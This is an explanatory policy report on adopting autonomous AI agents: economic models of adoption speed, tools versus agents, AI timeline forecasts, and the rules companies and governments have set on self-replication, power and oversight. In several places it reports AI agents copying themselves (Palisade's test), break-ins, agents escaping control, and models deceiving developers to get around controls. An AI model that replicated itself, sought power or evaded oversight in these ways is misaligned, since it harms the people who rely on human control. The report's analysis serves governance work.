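One argument for building agents quickly is that people miss out on benefits during any delay. Sytsma estimates that if agents became able to multiply rapidly one year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP. This overstates what the agents would add, because the method moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without them. Jones's scenario of longer lives is a stronger argument for speed. In a country of 100 million people, halving a 1% death rate would prevent 500,000 deaths a year, so that many more people would die for each year of delay.

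In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make the economic case for adopting new technology slowly. In their model, each sector chooses when to switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If it does, half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely.

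In their example, people start by putting the chance that a disaster is coming at 20%. If one is coming, it has about a 5% chance of arriving each year. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is for the least dangerous sectors to switch to the new technology first and for the others to follow as the estimated risk falls. The full switch takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

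If growth is 1.8 percentage points faster, the best adoption plan takes almost 60 years. Faster growth favors slower adoption in this model because a more powerful technology also does more damage if it goes wrong. And when benefits keep growing for a long time, a few years' delay loses only a small part of their total value. The result holds only for large damages. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

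Acemoglu and Lensman's model cannot handle RAND's average Agent World, because it discounts future output by 4% a year and a technology that grew by 5.8% a year forever would have infinite value. As the technology's growth rate approaches 4%, the best level of adoption in the model falls to zero. This extreme result is partly a product of the mathematics and would be a poor guide to policy. The two models were also built to answer different questions, since Sytsma assumes that the disaster that makes Acemoglu and Lensman cautious will not happen.

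Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early, because they pay for only part of the damage. Riskier sectors might also adopt it before safer ones. A social media company, for instance, could profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector according to the harm it could cause others. If that were too difficult, a government could let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until it seemed safer.

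Their argument assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) reaches a different conclusion by assuming that people learn from use. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and is especially attractive if people can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

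Learning from use can be harmful, however. An article in Business & Finance gives the example of the inventor Thomas Midgley, who developed Freon, a chemical for refrigerators, and a lead additive that made car engines run better. Freon released chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, and the additive caused lead poisoning. Governments eventually banned both products, but only after the products had done a great deal of harm.

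Gans's argument is therefore strongest for harms that appear gradually and people can undo. It is much weaker for an open-weight agent that can copy itself, because nobody can recall the copies. Learning from use doesn't require everyone to use agents at once. Developers learned a lot about how agents behave from the July break-ins, which happened during tests by a few organisations. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves suggest studying whether a few sectors could try a technology first, so the two sides could agree on small trials for dangers that people can contain.

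### Build tools instead?

Another proposal is to keep most of AI's benefits without building autonomous agents. Sytsma cites Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, as a leading supporter of tools that people can control. Tegmark thinks such tools could bring major advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risks of more general systems.

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, prefers AI that advises people to autonomous agents, and his reasons don't depend on a catastrophe. In a column in Gulf Times, he argues that making decisions helps people learn and gives them a sense of purpose. He also argues that autonomous agents would replace more workers, which would make it harder to share prosperity widely.

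His most original argument concerns bargaining. Suppose a part costs its seller $20 to make and is worth $80 to a buyer. Any price in between benefits both. But if the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $30 and the seller's agent refuses to accept less than $70, there is no sale and the two sides lose a joint gain of $60. People usually compromise before this happens, because they care about fairness or their reputation, or because they lose their nerve. An agent trained never to back down wouldn't compromise, whereas a human with an AI adviser could ignore its advice to hold out.

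Hadfield and Koh see a similar danger. A negotiator who seems less desperate for a deal has an advantage, so each side has reason to choose an agent that puts little weight on reaching one. Yet they also describe how agents could cooperate better than people can. If two agents could read each other's program code, each could commit to cooperating only if the other was certain to do the same. Whether agents would make bargaining worse therefore depends partly on rules about what they must disclose.

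The usual objection to building AI tools instead of agents is that the tools won't last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent, more efficient and more valuable than tools. A chemistry tool, for example, might suggest an experiment and wait for a person to run it. An agent could run the experiment, learn from the result and choose the next one. A company that relied on the tool would learn more slowly, so its competitors would have a reason to switch to agents.

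*Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI tool asked for the best plan might recommend that its owner use it as an agent, since it could be the most capable resource the owner has. The owner could refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that models become more like agents as they are trained to solve harder problems, and that developers encourage this because customers want it.

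Recent products support Gwern's prediction about what companies would build, and RAND's growth gap shows how strong the incentive could become. But the claim that agents perform better is about what their owners gain. If owners had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, tools might be a better investment than agents in some fields. Companies also may not prefer the more capable system. A hospital, for example, may value a doctor's approval of each treatment more than a faster decision.

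A ban on building agents would be hard to define, because the same model can be a tool or the core of an agent, depending mainly on its harness and the permissions people give it. A rule could instead restrict which actions an AI system may take without a person's approval. But as the previous section described, a busy person may approve almost everything without checking it. A government also couldn't easily enforce such a rule on people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

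### Prepare institutions first

*Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build the capacity to govern AI now, whether or not they expect things to go well. This is meant to let them avoid choosing between acting too early, which may hold back useful technology or produce bad rules, and acting too late, when they may no longer have much influence.

This position is attractive because many preparations would be useful however AI develops. Inspectors who can test agents, courts that can decide who pays for damage, and a way to identify an agent's owner would help against both ordinary fraud and an agent that escaped control. Hadfield and Koh expect markets to need new institutions once agents take part in them. Those who see AI as a normal technology also favour stronger institutions, though they expect to have more time to build them.

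Preparation doesn't settle what to do if a dangerous agent is ready before the institutions are. For example, a government that has hired inspectors still has to decide whether to let a company release a model the inspectors can't understand. Supporters of preparation may then still have to choose between building quickly and waiting.

### Forecasts and the time left to learn

Much of the disagreement is about how much time remains. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new AI Futures Project forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the world's best ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive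 before 2028.

METR's November study of Anthropic did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. They calculated from its estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of reaching that level by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

The change was abrupt. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November they estimated that AI's contribution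 to research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is reasonable, but this one relies heavily on a single company. It is also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and the simpler ones gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. However, some of those methods use Anthropic's data and another depends on METR's estimate being correct, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

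If the forecast is right, adopting agents over 40 years while watching for trouble would help little. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, one year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one only from 20% to about 19%, while twenty years would lower it to 8%. Two people could agree about the value of money, the danger and the benefits of learning, and still disagree about policy because one expects to have a year to learn and the other expects decades.

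An early date brings both the dangers and the benefits closer, so it doesn't favour caution by itself. Someone who trusts current safety methods might see it as a reason to prepare for rapid growth. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on course to make such a system safe, so they want an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement. They also fear that China could steal the training methods, which others might see as a reason to stay ahead.

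The forecast covers when AI could do research, not when the rest of the economy would change. If hospitals and factories took many years to adopt it, as the normal-technology view predicts, much of the gains RAND describes would come later, but the risk from an escaped agent might not.

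## What have companies and governments decided?

Companies and governments have written far more rules about oversight than about replication or power. Most of these rules require developers to publish safety plans, test their models and report accidents, and very few limit what an agent may do.

### Replication

Several AI companies' safety policies include capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports that Anthropic dropped self-replication from its thresholds in February 2026, three months before Palisade Research published its experiment. But according to Anthropic's own documents, the main change came much earlier.

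| Version of Anthropic's policy | How it treats replication |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Reaching the threshold triggers stronger safeguards |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Reaching a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities prompts more tests and faster preparation |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The checkpoint is a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours, with replication named as a related concern |
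| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Neither replication nor the checkpoint is among the thresholds |

Anthropic explains the 2024 change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It had adopted the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and then decided that replication, at the levels it had first considered, didn't require the next tier of safeguards, called ASL-3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still says autonomous replication "may warrant similar attention", but the threshold table in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits it.

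Anthropic (2026) said it made the 2026 rewrite because tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It gave no reason specific to replication.

Anthropic removed the automatic trigger seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, the oldest model in Palisade's comparison. This timing weakens the argument in Live in the Future that the safeguards were weakened as the models got better at copying. Restoring the trigger would change little today, because it called for ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic has applied to its relevant models since May 2025. A more serious problem is that Anthropic never set a higher threshold. The reason it gave in 2024 covered only the levels of ability it had first considered, and agents have since become much better at replicating.

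In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both removed self-replication from the risk thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, included the ability to survive and replicate with little human help in its highest risk level for autonomy. The April 2025 version lists replication as a "research category", which OpenAI studies without tying it to required safeguards. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold but added one for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control.

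International statements have been stricter, but none is law. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement* of May 2024, more than two dozen governments and the European Union recognised replication without explicit human approval as a possible source of severe risk. Scientists from China and Western countries had gone further that March at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing, declaring that AI systems must not have the ability to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as an example.

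The Beijing wording forbids AI systems from being able to copy themselves without authorisation, which is much stricter than forbidding the copying itself. Anyone can download the Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's test, so a ban on the ability would come too late for that model. Enforcing a ban on unauthorised copying would still require somebody to detect the copies.

### Power

The Beijing statement also declared that no AI system should unduly increase its own power and influence. None of the American state laws described below limits the money, compute or accounts an agent may control.

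Most existing limits on agents come from rules written for people. A bank's identity check makes it hard for an agent to open its own account, but an agent that spends from its user's account doesn't need to pass one, because the user already has. Its limits are the permissions the user grants and any approval steps the company has built in.

The United States restricts access to compute to keep it from Chinese companies. Since 19 November, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they are in data centres that supply those companies with significant computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule would not stop an agent from renting a few GPUs under an American customer's name.

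Identity checks for renting compute would address this more directly. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Even if every customer were checked, an agent could still rent under an accomplice's name or run on a stolen machine.

Identifiers for agents are also still only proposals. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an identifier to each running system, so that people who deal with it can look up what it is and how it has behaved. Hadfield and Koh's proposed register of owners would name someone to hold responsible. An agent in hiding wouldn't identify itself, but shops and banks could refuse agents that lacked an identifier, though this would work only if enough of them did.

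### Oversight

Three American states have passed laws covering the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises these laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

| Law | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
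| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a developer's revenue for the year, and the threat to its reputation may matter more.

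A reporting deadline also helps only after somebody notices the incident. Anthropic discovered its January break-in in August, so even with a 72-hour deadline, the report would have come about seven months after the break-in. Some incidents may not qualify for reporting. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An unauthorised copy of a model running quietly on a rented server might meet neither condition.

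The European Union's rules come closest to naming all three dangers. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, and lists self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. If a model's weights leave the company without authorisation, including when the model itself copies them out, the developer should report it within five days. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these developers began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

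Britain has proposed principles before legislation. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact has no start date or penalty yet.

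The US federal government has so far relied on promises. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

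Courts may add a stronger incentive. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The case is undecided, but since July no developer can easily claim that such an attack is unforeseeable.

### Calls to slow down

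In June, Anthropic published a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on AI systems that design and train their own successors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the paper supported a pause only if several well-resourced companies near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Some observers suspected the paper was meant to generate publicity, because Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering the week before. The company had also just weakened its promise to pause.

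Until February, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund regret the loss of that commitment, because a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. But they note that a footnote had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them, and they conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

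The new policy makes some delays depend on rivals. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors at or near that level can make that case and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor at or near that level cannot make the case. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic announced in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met that threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

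More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws went further and urged the companies to pace development together until safety research had caught up.

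Doubts inside the companies have since grown. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an internal test.

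Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic is really improving its models at twice the old pace, six weeks now brings about as much progress as three months did before, but it is still very little time to pass a law.

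*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and give governments a way to control the pace of all frontier AI development.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 0 and its rival gains 4. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both slow down than if they both race.

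A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in every case, as long as the regulator caught more than half of those who raced. A company won't trust a slowdown it can't verify, which is why the July letter calls for technical tools as well as rules.

The same problem exists between countries. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI will bring great benefits and companies can build it safely. His company and its rivals have commercial reasons to agree with him. The company, Anthropic, was valued at $965 billion when it prepared to sell shares.

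Governments can still act quickly. Nolan reports that export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The US government therefore already has some power to hold back a model, but it used that power with few published rules.

### Models already released

All these measures work only if a government can find the developer and the developer can still withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw those copies, even if fined.

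Governments could still require tests before a developer publishes new weights, but that would have drawbacks because many researchers and small companies rely on open-weight models. An open letter in the summer of 2026 defended these models as part of a long tradition of improving on existing technology. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't sign the letter but said it had never advocated a ban. Amodei instead called for action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Such action might slow the next generation of open-weight models.

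For models already available, governments would have to act on the computers instead. They could require device makers to fix weak passwords, ask internet providers to isolate infected machines, and prosecute people who launch agents to break into other people's systems. The three state laws require none of this because they regulate the companies that develop models.
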